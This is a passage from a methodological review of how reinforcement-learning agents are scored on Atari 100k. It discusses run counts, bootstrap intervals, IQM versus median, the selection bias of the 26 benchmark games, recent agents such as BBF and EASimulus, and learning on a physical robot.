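The safest remedy is to rerun the competing algorithms and score them all by one rule. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) did this for agents that learn from recorded play, because an average over late checkpoints and a final score measure different things. It also scored its own agent by the late-checkpoint rule and concluded that its lead did not depend on the choice. Rerunning algorithms on Atari takes a lot of compute, but researchers can avoid some reruns by publishing full learning curves, as Machado and colleagues did, so that others can apply whichever rule they need.

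### A competition that keeps the best snapshot

Best-score rules remain in use where they suit the task. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents AAArena, a benchmark in which language models write programs that play 12 games from a student competition at Tsinghua University. A model improves its program by studying matches, while its own weights stay fixed. It may request 128 small matches against opponents of its choice and 16 evaluations against the full pool of human-written programs. The model's score is the highest Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) that any version of its program earned in the full evaluations.

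Yang and colleagues count the best snapshot so that later revisions can explore without losing a stronger one. GLM-5.3 needed this freedom in the game Dorado, where it tried changes that dropped its program to ranks 46 and 43, then went back to its best version and finished second. If only the final score counted, a model would have reason to stop experimenting as its budget ran out.

The rule is better justified here than it was for CURL, because it applies to all the models, the evaluations that select the snapshot count against a budget, and a program is easy to save and submit. But the evaluation that selects a snapshot also supplies its reported rating, so some upward bias probably remains.

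The rule also makes larger budgets look at least as good as smaller ones. Yang and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 three times the budget on four games where it had done poorly. Its rating rose in two games and stayed the same in the other two, but it could not have fallen even if every later version of the program had been worse.

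## Chance variation and the choice of average

Two research groups that use the same scoring rule can still get different scores from the same algorithm, because training runs vary by chance. Each run starts from different random weights, takes different random actions and draws different batches from the replay buffer. Bista also lists randomness in the game, in the test episodes and in the GPU, which does not always return exactly the same result for the same calculation. Fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, does not remove this variation. Agarwal and colleagues made two sets of 100 DER runs on Atari 100k with the same seeds, and a run's score was a poor guide to the score of the other run with the same seed.

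Small early differences can grow because an agent's play becomes its training data. On Atari 100k, an agent that first finds a reward at step 10,000 has 90,000 steps left to learn from it, while one that finds it at step 80,000 has 20,000. In a run of 50 million steps, the same 70,000-step delay is 0.14% of the budget. Agarwal and colleagues also list exploration with little data as a source of extra variation, but they did not run the same agents for longer to measure it.

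### One hundred runs per game

Most earlier papers on Atari 100k used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained six agents (DER, OTRainbow, DrQ, DrQ(ε), CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 games, and trained DER another 100 times per game as a check. The 18,200 runs took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. The team then drew small random sets from the 100 runs, many thousands of times, to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported.

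Median scores varied widely. With five runs per game, the plausible range was 0.01 to 0.21 for DrQ(ε)'s lead over DER and −0.09 to 0.18 for SPR's lead over DrQ. The second range includes zero, so five runs were too few to tell whether SPR beats DrQ. SPR's lead over DER was also unclear with 5 to 15 runs but became clear with more, so an unclear difference does not show that two algorithms perform equally well.

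The larger experiment also cast doubt on the DrQ paper's ranking of OTRainbow above DER, suggesting that DER may be better. Some of this change could come from the set-up, since Agarwal and colleagues had to rewrite both agents and gave DER ten-step targets instead of twenty-step ones. CURL's published lead over DER came instead from the mismatch in scoring rules.

With few runs, the median is biased as well as noisy. Suppose three games have true average scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, so the true median is 0.2. Because measured averages contain noise, the measured median will usually be the higher of the two low scores, which tends to be above 0.2. For SPR, the expected median with 3 runs differed by 0.05 from the expected median with 100 runs, while the expected IQM differed by only 0.006.

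Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. With the median, it took about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The IQM required fewer runs. Since few groups can do 100 runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues recommended several tools for reporting results from a handful of runs.

### Confidence intervals

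A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the score an agent would get with unlimited runs. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true score. Agarwal and colleagues compute it with a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many scores as there are runs, at random from those runs. The same score may come up more than once.
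2. Calculate the average over all games from the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this 50,000 times and keep the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means that scores are drawn separately for each game, so every game keeps its weight. For example, each repetition in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) draws three scores for each of 56 games.

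Suppose an agent scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in three runs of one game and 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 in three runs of another, for a mean of 0.55. Resampling the scores with replacement within each game might give 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, with a mean of 0.60. Another resample might give 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, 0.5, 1.0, with a mean of 0.40. Over all possible resamples, the 95% interval for the mean runs from 0.38 to 0.72.

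The bootstrap only reuses scores the agent got, so it underestimates uncertainty when there are few runs. With three runs, this alone makes an interval for the mean about 18% too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals for averages over the 26 games were reliable with about 10 or more runs, while intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are more pessimistic. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small classic problems about 334,000 times each to get nearly exact true scores to check the intervals against. When every problem had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only at 50 to 100 runs per problem. Their standard was stricter, because the intervals of all eight algorithms had to be right at once. They also pooled fewer tasks and used the mean. They conclude that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computation,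 and that researchers should rely more on controlled experiments that show why an algorithm works.

A few runs can also agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, trained its baselines with 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks. On average, the interval around the mean was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first runs happened to agree.

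### One huge score

The choice of average can matter as much as the number of runs. Here are two invented agents, each run once on each of eight games.

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Agent D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

D wins seven of the eight games, but C has a huge score in the last one.

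| Measure | Agent C | Agent D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.90 | 0.80 | C |
| Median | 0.55 | 0.75 | D |
| IQM | 0.55 | 0.75 | D |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.28 | D |

If C had scored 0.9 in game 8, its mean would have been 0.55 and D would have led on every measure. C's huge score in that game puts it ahead of D by mean but doesn't change its IQM, which drops C's two highest scores either way. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, the human reference level, with scores above 1 counted as 1.

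A performance profile avoids choosing an average. It is a curve that shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that beat it.

| Share of runs above | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Agent D | 75% | 12.5% | 0% |

If one agent's curve is higher throughout, that agent leads on the mean, the median and the IQM. Here the curves cross, so the winner depends on which part of the score range matters. When no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean, so C's long, thin tail gives it the higher mean. Real profiles can also cross. After 200 million frames, IQN's curve was above Rainbow's for scores over 2 and below it for lower scores.

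The probability of improvement is the chance that one agent beats another on a randomly chosen game. For each game, researchers compare every run of one agent with every run of the other and count a tie as half a win. If X scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 and Y scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, X wins six of the nine comparisons, a proportion of 0.67. The final figure is the average of these proportions over all games. In the example above, D's probability of improvement over C is 0.875.

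This measure ignores the size of a win, so an agent that is 1% better everywhere gets the same score as one that is twice as good. It is useful for testing claims that one agent is better than another. On Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues found only a 40–50% chance that the agent UCB-DrAC beat an earlier one, PLR, although the paper introducing UCB-DrAC had claimed an improvement.

### Objections to these tools

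In *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) object that on Atari 100k the interquartile mean (IQM) removes whole games, not just stray runs. With five runs on each of 26 games, it drops the lowest 32 and the highest 32 of 130 scores, about six games' worth at each end. Almost all runs of Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull fall in the top quarter, and almost all runs of Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway fall in the bottom quarter. Four well-known model-based agents had an average human-normalized score of 0.014 in Seaquest, so an agent could score five times that without changing its IQM.

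One proposal is to split the 26 games into 13 on which agents do well and 13 on which humans do much better, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. With two games, scores of 0.1 and 11 have a higher ordinary mean than 0.2 and 10, but a lower harmonic mean (0.20 against 0.39). The harmonic mean therefore rewards progress on hard games. But the split depends on four particular agents, and one game can still dominate the ordinary mean within each half.

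The IQM can also hide failed runs. *SUN* (2026) compared exploration methods on simulated mazes, and one method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. *SUN* treats this as an argument for the IQM, which describes typical performance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns against trimming such runs because doing so hides a real weakness. It found rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment it tested, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff every time. Which view is right depends on whether the user can retrain after a failure, but a performance profile shows the failures in either case.

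The usual method for computing confidence intervals resamples the runs but keeps the games fixed, so the intervals show only how much the results would vary if researchers repeated the experiment on the same 26 games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, for agents trained for 200 million frames, the intervals became much wider.

### Korkmaz's seven algorithms

In the table of seven algorithms at 100,000 steps, dueling has the highest median and double DQN the highest mean. Korkmaz reports no IQM but gives a standard error for each score, which estimates how far the score would typically fall from the true value. The standard error of the gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and a gap smaller than two of its standard errors could easily be due to chance.

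Dueling's lead over C51 on the median is about 13 standard errors, while double DQN's lead over dueling on the mean is only 1.2. The same calculation for all 21 pairs sorts the algorithms into groups, with gaps of at least two standard errors between algorithms in different groups and smaller gaps within each group.

| Measure | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Dueling | C51, double DQN, prioritised, QR-DQN | IQN, DQN |
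| Mean | Double DQN, C51, dueling, prioritised | QR-DQN, IQN | DQN |

With 21 comparisons, about one would pass this test by chance even if all the algorithms were equal. Bista recommends correcting for this, which here raises the threshold to about three standard errors. Double DQN's lead over IQN on the median (2.1 standard errors) then no longer passes, and IQN's lead over DQN on the mean (3.0) is borderline. The threshold should be higher still if the standard errors come from only a few runs.

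In four of the 11 pairs that changed order between the two budgets, the gap at 100,000 steps is under two standard errors, so the reversal may be noise. In the other seven, the gap is at least two standard errors. At 100,000 steps, dueling leads C51, QR-DQN and IQN, while IQN also trails C51, double DQN, prioritised replay and QR-DQN. The long-run medians used for the comparison have no error estimates, so even these seven reversals can be checked for noise only at 100,000 steps.

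### What would show a real reversal?

Two equally good algorithms will swap ranks between two budgets about half the time by chance. A change in ranking is therefore weak evidence that two algorithms' learning curves cross.

Confidence intervals (95%) for the difference between the two algorithms at each budget would be stronger evidence, given enough runs for the intervals to be reliable. If the interval lies entirely above zero at the small budget and entirely below zero at the large one, the reversal is probably real. If the algorithms were truly tied at one of the budgets, this would happen at most about 2.5% of the time. Comparing the agents' separate intervals is a cruder check, because they can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

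In SimPLe's experiments, Rainbow's later lead over PPO is fairly firm, but PPO's earlier lead may be due to chance. Rainbow won 27 of 36 games at 500,000 steps, and equal agents would produce a split this uneven about 0.4% of the time. PPO had earlier led by 23 games to 13, a split that would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

The number of runs needed depends on the smaller of the two gaps. If Δ is the gap and σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs, the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at 95% confidence is

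runs per algorithm ≈ 15.7 · (σ / Δ)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many runs it takes to detect a gain in language-model training. The number quadruples when the gain halves. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99.

Testing even a large gap between agents convincingly takes a lot of compute. At the running times Obando-Ceron and colleagues reported, running each of two agents ten times on each of the 26 games would take about 43 to 87 GPU-days at 100,000 steps and 520 to 1,040 GPU-days at 40 million frames.

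### Do recent papers follow the advice?

Recent papers have largely adopted the statistical tools but not the larger number of runs. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports the IQM, bootstrap intervals, performance profiles and the probability of improvement on Atari 100k. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* reports four averages with intervals and plots the IQM against training frames, so readers can check whether the curves cross. It uses five runs per game on ten games, and four runs per game for the competing agent DreamerV3.

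*MHWA* (2026) trained its agent three times on each of 14 Atari games. The interquartile means of the three runs were 0.837, 0.922 and 0.844, but the bootstrap interval extends from 0.736 to 1.031 because scores in individual games varied far more than these means. In Atlantis, the best run scored 3.3 million points and the worst 0.67 million.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five copies of BBF into one agent. With five runs per game on Atari 100k, the ensemble's IQM was 0.96, against 0.84 for a single BBF. The paper also reports intervals and a performance profile. The ensemble beat BBF in 15 of the 26 games. Two equally good agents would split the games at least that unevenly more than half the time, so the count of wins adds little to the evidence from the IQM.

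*NASDAQ* (2026) gives intervals for individual games, where five runs are too few, but not for the interquartile means (IQMs) that readers would use to rank the agents. Its own agent has an IQM of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for SPR and 0.41 for MR.Q. Gaps of 0.01 from five runs do not establish any order among the three. The highest IQM in the table, 0.54 for DreamerV3, comes from that agent's original paper.

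## What a score at one budget says about other budgets, games and uses

When a paper reports that agent A scores higher than agent B after N environment steps, readers tend to conclude that A is the better agent. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The difference is real, so a fresh set of runs would give the same order.
2. N is the budget that matters for the intended use.
3. The test games represent the tasks of interest.
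4. Whoever uses the agents will keep the settings from the test.

When one of them fails, part of the result usually survives.

### If the difference is not real

If the gap between A and B could be due to chance, the study doesn't show which is better. If it has enough runs to make the confidence intervals narrow, it still shows that the two perform about equally well at N, so a user can choose the one that needs less compute. If the intervals are wide, one could still be much better than the other.

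Scores can also change when another group reruns the same code. *Simulus* (2025) reports a mean human-normalised score of 1.645 on the 26 games of Atari 100k for its model-based agent, also called Simulus. *From Observations to Events* reran the agent and got 1.609. Scores on some individual games changed much more, from 3,612 to 4,594 in Chopper Command and from 93,433 to 77,456 in Crazy Climber. The second paper's agent, EASimulus, is Simulus with an added task of predicting significant changes in what it observes. Its mean of 1.818 is 13% above the rerun and 10.5% above the original figure, so the gain is similar with either baseline.

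The median can depend on a single game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero, gives the agent a median of 1.160. Schwarzer and colleagues give 1.116, and *EfficientZero V2* (2024) gives 1.090. The last two medians differ because the papers list different scores for Qbert, 14,448.5 and 13,781.9. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th highest scores, and Qbert's is the 14th.

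### If another budget matters

If the user can run more than N steps, they can still get at least A's score at N by saving the policy at that point. B may score higher with the extra steps, so the order of A and B remains uncertain. If the user must stop before N steps, the score at N establishes neither the order nor a minimum score, because it doesn't show how early the agent reached it.

BBF kept its lead over its predecessors at 1 million steps. *From Observations to Events* reports a similar test with EADream, which adds the same prediction task to the model-based agent DreamerV3.

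| Measure on the 26 games | EADream | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 100,000 steps | 1.290 | 1.150 |
| Mean, 1 million steps | 5.273 | 2.213 |
| Median, 100,000 steps | 0.651 | 0.575 |
| Median, 1 million steps | 1.188 | 0.782 |
| Games above human, 100,000 steps | 12 | 10 |
| Games above human, 1 million steps | 17 | 10 |

The order is the same at both budgets, but EADream's lead in mean score grows from 12% to 138%. Part of that growth is probably an artefact, because DreamerV3's scores at 1 million steps come from runs with a budget of 200 million, and its settings may not have suited a short run. Two games, Gopher and Up N Down, also account for 2.9 of the 5.27 points in EADream's mean. Without them, the means are about 2.5 for EADream and 1.7 for DreamerV3, so EADream is still clearly ahead.

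More play did not raise scores in every game. In Chopper Command, EADream scored 904 points after 100,000 steps but 647 after 1 million, below random play's 811. A user would have been better off keeping the earlier policy.

### How the 26 games were chosen

Korkmaz calls the choice of games selection bias, because Kaiser and colleagues kept only those in which SimPLe or Rainbow beat random play after 100,000 steps. This rule excluded any game in which only some other algorithm learns quickly. Korkmaz adds that Rainbow was a questionable basis for choosing games, because its reputation came from runs of 200 million frames.

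The rule also tends to raise every agent's average, because it removed games in which early learning is hardest. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe the remaining 26 as games that do not require advanced exploration or memory. There are exceptions, because a score slightly above random play was enough for a game to be included. In Private Eye, one of the 26, random play scores 25, BBF 41, EfficientZero V2 100 and the human reference player 69,571, so one can infer almost nothing about skill from the differences between agents in that game.

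### BBF on the games left out

Schwarzer and colleagues developed BBF on the 26 games, so they may have overfitted it to those games. To check, they ran it on 29 other Atari games.

Removing any one of the tested BBF components, at a replay ratio of 2, lowered the interquartile mean (IQM) on the 29 new games, generally by more than on the original 26. The components included the stronger resets, the larger network, the changing target length and weight decay. If they had merely suited the original 26 games, removing them would have lowered the score less on the new ones.

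With a replay ratio of 8 and sticky actions, BBF scored much worse on the 29 left-out games than on the 26 selected ones. DQN did too, even after 500 times as much training, and BBF roughly matched it on both sets. The selection rule removed games that are slow to start, which could explain BBF's low scores on the left-out games but not DQN's after 50 million steps. The left-out games seem to be harder, relative to the human reference, at any budget in common use.

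The standard version of Atari 100k does not use sticky actions, but turning them on did not significantly change BBF's IQM, either on the 26 games or on all 55.

These tests are good evidence that BBF is not overfitted to the 26 games. They only partly answer Korkmaz, whose complaint is about how algorithms are ranked. Of the seven algorithms Korkmaz compared, only DQN appears in the test on the two sets of games, and it had far more data than BBF. Nobody seems to have checked whether a plain dueling network would do better or worse than Rainbow on the other 29 games after 100,000 steps. All 55 games come from one console, so for a task that looks nothing like an Atari game, the ranking is at most a reason to try the leading agents first.

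### The mix of games inside the benchmark

The ranking can change even within the 26 games. Lim and colleagues' paper on performance asymmetry splits them into 13 that suit agents and 13 that suit humans. DIAMOND, which learns inside a detailed simulation of the game's images, had the best overall mean of the model-based agents they compared, 1.46, but did worst on the games that suit humans. Its mean on the games that suit agents was 21 times its mean on those that suit humans.

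The games that suit humans tend to offer more actions and more often involve shooting. Shooting makes the value of a state hard to learn, because the outcome depends on the timing of the shot and on what the player does next. In Bank Heist, for example, the player drops dynamite that explodes a few seconds later. The top-ranked algorithm overall would have been a poor choice for a task with many actions and delayed effects.

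### Is Atari 100k saturated?

EfficientZero and BBF both score above the human reference by interquartile mean (IQM), but EfficientZero beats it in only 14 of the 26 games and BBF in 12.

Both can be true because an agent's normalised score can fall little more than 1 point below the human's but can exceed it by any amount. The middle half of BBF's game averages runs from about 0.3 in Qbert to 3.6 in Assault. Its scores of 2.2 in Kangaroo and 1.9 in Crazy Climber offset its 0.45 in Asterix and 0.50 in Gopher. The optimality gap, which counts any score above 1 as 1, is still 0.344 for BBF and 0.371 for EfficientZero.

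The two agents also succeed in different games. Of the two, only EfficientZero beats the human score in Asterix, Gopher, Kung Fu Master and Qbert, and only BBF beats it in Chopper Command and Kangaroo. At least one of them beats it in 16 games. EfficientZero V2 adds Bank Heist to these, and EASimulus adds Freeway, where EfficientZero V2 scores 0.

In the remaining eight games (Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest), no agent in the score tables of the BBF, EfficientZero V2, EASimulus and Feigenbaum papers reaches the human reference after 100,000 steps. All eight are in the half of the games that suits humans. Even at 1 million steps, EADream passes the human reference in only one of them, Battle Zone.

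Human-level average performance is no longer a useful target because agents have reached it, although nearly a third of the games are still far from solved. Researchers could add more games, set a higher target or shrink the budget. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF at a replay ratio of 2, with sticky actions, scored higher after 50,000 steps than most other recent agents had after 100,000 steps without sticky actions.

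### The best results of 2025 and 2026

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the best Atari 100k agent in July 2025, and none of the later agents in the table below beats EfficientZero V2's mean or BBF's IQM. The mean and median for MeanQ-BBF, the ensemble of Feigenbaum and colleagues, are calculated from its per-game scores, as are the last-column counts for MeanQ-BBF and EfficientZero V2.

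| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBF (2023) | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2.428 | 1.286 | – | 15 |
| Simulus (2025), rerun | 1.609 | 0.737 | 0.913 | 12 |
| EASimulus (2026) | 1.818 | 0.773 | 1.004 | 12 |
| MeanQ-BBF (2026) | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 10 |

*From Observations to Events* describes EASimulus as the first model-based agent with an IQM above human level. EfficientZero, also model-based, had already reached an IQM of 1.020, so the claim holds only among agents that do not search ahead before each move. The paper leaves search agents out of its comparison.

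MeanQ-BBF used a replay ratio of 2 to save computation, and a single BBF at that ratio scored 0.84. The ensemble needed about eight times the GPU time of the single agent. Feigenbaum and colleagues also tried widening one BBF network to roughly the same number of weights as the ensemble, but it scored only 0.72, worse than the original, and took 14 times the computation. The ensemble is therefore a better use of extra weights than a wider network, but it may not be the best use of extra computation. Raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 takes only about four times the computation, and Schwarzer and colleagues reported 1.045 at that setting. The two sets of runs are not directly comparable, and Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their ensemble to improve at a higher ratio too.

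*JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) addresses DIAMOND's weakness by simulating a compressed version of the game instead of its full images. Its agent is competitive with DIAMOND on the mean, does better in many games with low scores, and trains in 38 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 98 for DIAMOND.

The newer papers vary in how far they tested beyond the benchmark:

- Feigenbaum and colleagues report no larger budget, no other games and no sticky actions.
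- *From Observations to Events* ran EADream for 1 million steps, tested EASimulus on Craftax, an open-world game similar to Minecraft, and tested EADream on simulated control tasks. It reports no test with sticky actions.
- The *JEDI* paper adds tasks from Craftium, a 3D game environment. It also made the length of each action vary at random between 2 and 6 frames in three Atari games, and JEDI consistently beat DreamerV3 there.
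- *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* adds Procgen, with its randomly generated levels.

Results on a second benchmark are useful evidence that a method is general, but weaker evidence about the order of agents on Atari 100k, because the competing agents are usually different. Running the same agents on the 29 left-out games would test that order directly, and BBF's published scores on all 55 games would reduce the number of new runs needed.

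### If the settings change in use

The *JEDI* paper reports, for each game, the better result from two batch sizes. Someone with a new game would have to train with both, which takes 200,000 steps in total. The published score, like SUNRISE's, therefore comes from a procedure that uses more than the stated budget.

The evaluation in *From Observations to Events* is closer to how people would use an agent. Its new hyperparameters were tuned on six of the 26 Atari games and kept at those values for the control tasks and Craftax. Where settings carry over like this, the test score is a fair guide to the performance a user will get, though tuning slightly raises the scores on those six games.

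If the user plans to retune, A's test score is roughly a lower bound on what a tuned A would score on the same games, but either A or B could rank higher after tuning, because good settings change with the game and the budget. If the task is different and the user cannot retune, the score shows only that good settings exist for some games.

### Learning on a physical machine

A small interaction budget is realistic when the agent has to learn on a machine that runs in real time. One run on each of the 26 games takes a total of about 48 hours of play at 100,000 steps per game and 2.7 years at 50 million.

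Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built such a machine for under $1,000. A small robot moves an ordinary Atari joystick while a camera watches a screen. The game runs in an emulator on a small computer, not on an Atari console. The screen also shows coded markers that encode the agent's reward. At first, the gears in the cheaper motors wore out, and so did the joystick until the researchers made the robot's movements smoother. After that, the system ran for weeks without a mechanical failure.

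The agent learned all six games the researchers tried with one set of hyperparameters, in about five and a half hours each. It chose an action 15 times a second, as Atari agents usually do, so each run had about 300,000 environment steps, three times the budget of Atari 100k. The 600,000 "steps" in the paper's settings are camera frames.

Unlike in Atari 100k, the game in this set-up does not wait for the agent. About 165 milliseconds, or two and a half decisions, pass between an image and the resulting joystick movement, not counting the time the network needs to choose. Learning also has to fit between decisions, and the agent made one update for every two decisions. BBF makes eight updates per decision, which would be 120 a second at 15 decisions a second, but its published running time works out at about 22 a second. On that hardware, BBF could not keep up unless the machine paused to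 let it learn. Atari 100k limits only the number of steps, while a physical machine also limits the computation per step.

Javed and colleagues tested one agent, so their results do not show whether the Atari 100k ranking would hold on the robot. The delay and the limit on updates are reasons to doubt that it would.

They also found that scores fell in all six games when they moved policies, after six hours of learning, to a second robot of the same design. Scores fell most in the games where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way and then narrowly missed the ball. In two games the researchers let the agent keep learning on the new robot, and its play improved. When an agent has to move between robots, the ability to adapt within a few hours is valuable even if a slower learner would eventually play better.

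### When a simulator is fast

The emulator can run 50 million steps in under six hours at the speed Kaiser and colleagues measured (0.4 milliseconds per step), while BBF needs ten hours to learn from 100,000 steps. If the agent will only play in the emulator, a user should therefore compare agents at equal computing time or after long runs. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* reports its main results after 200 million frames. Its tests of individual components stop at 100 million, so applying their results to the longer runs assumes that a component's value is similar at both budgets. That is a fairly safe assumption at this scale, where rankings seem to change less.

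Long training in a simulator may also help an agent that will later run on a physical machine, but only if the simulator is accurate enough. Javed and colleagues suggest training policies for hundreds of millions of simulated frames and then testing them on their robot. Their policies lost so much performance when moved between two nearly identical robots that they expect a larger loss in the move from simulation. If they are right, the interaction budget on the physical machine matters again, because the agent has to make up the loss by learning there.
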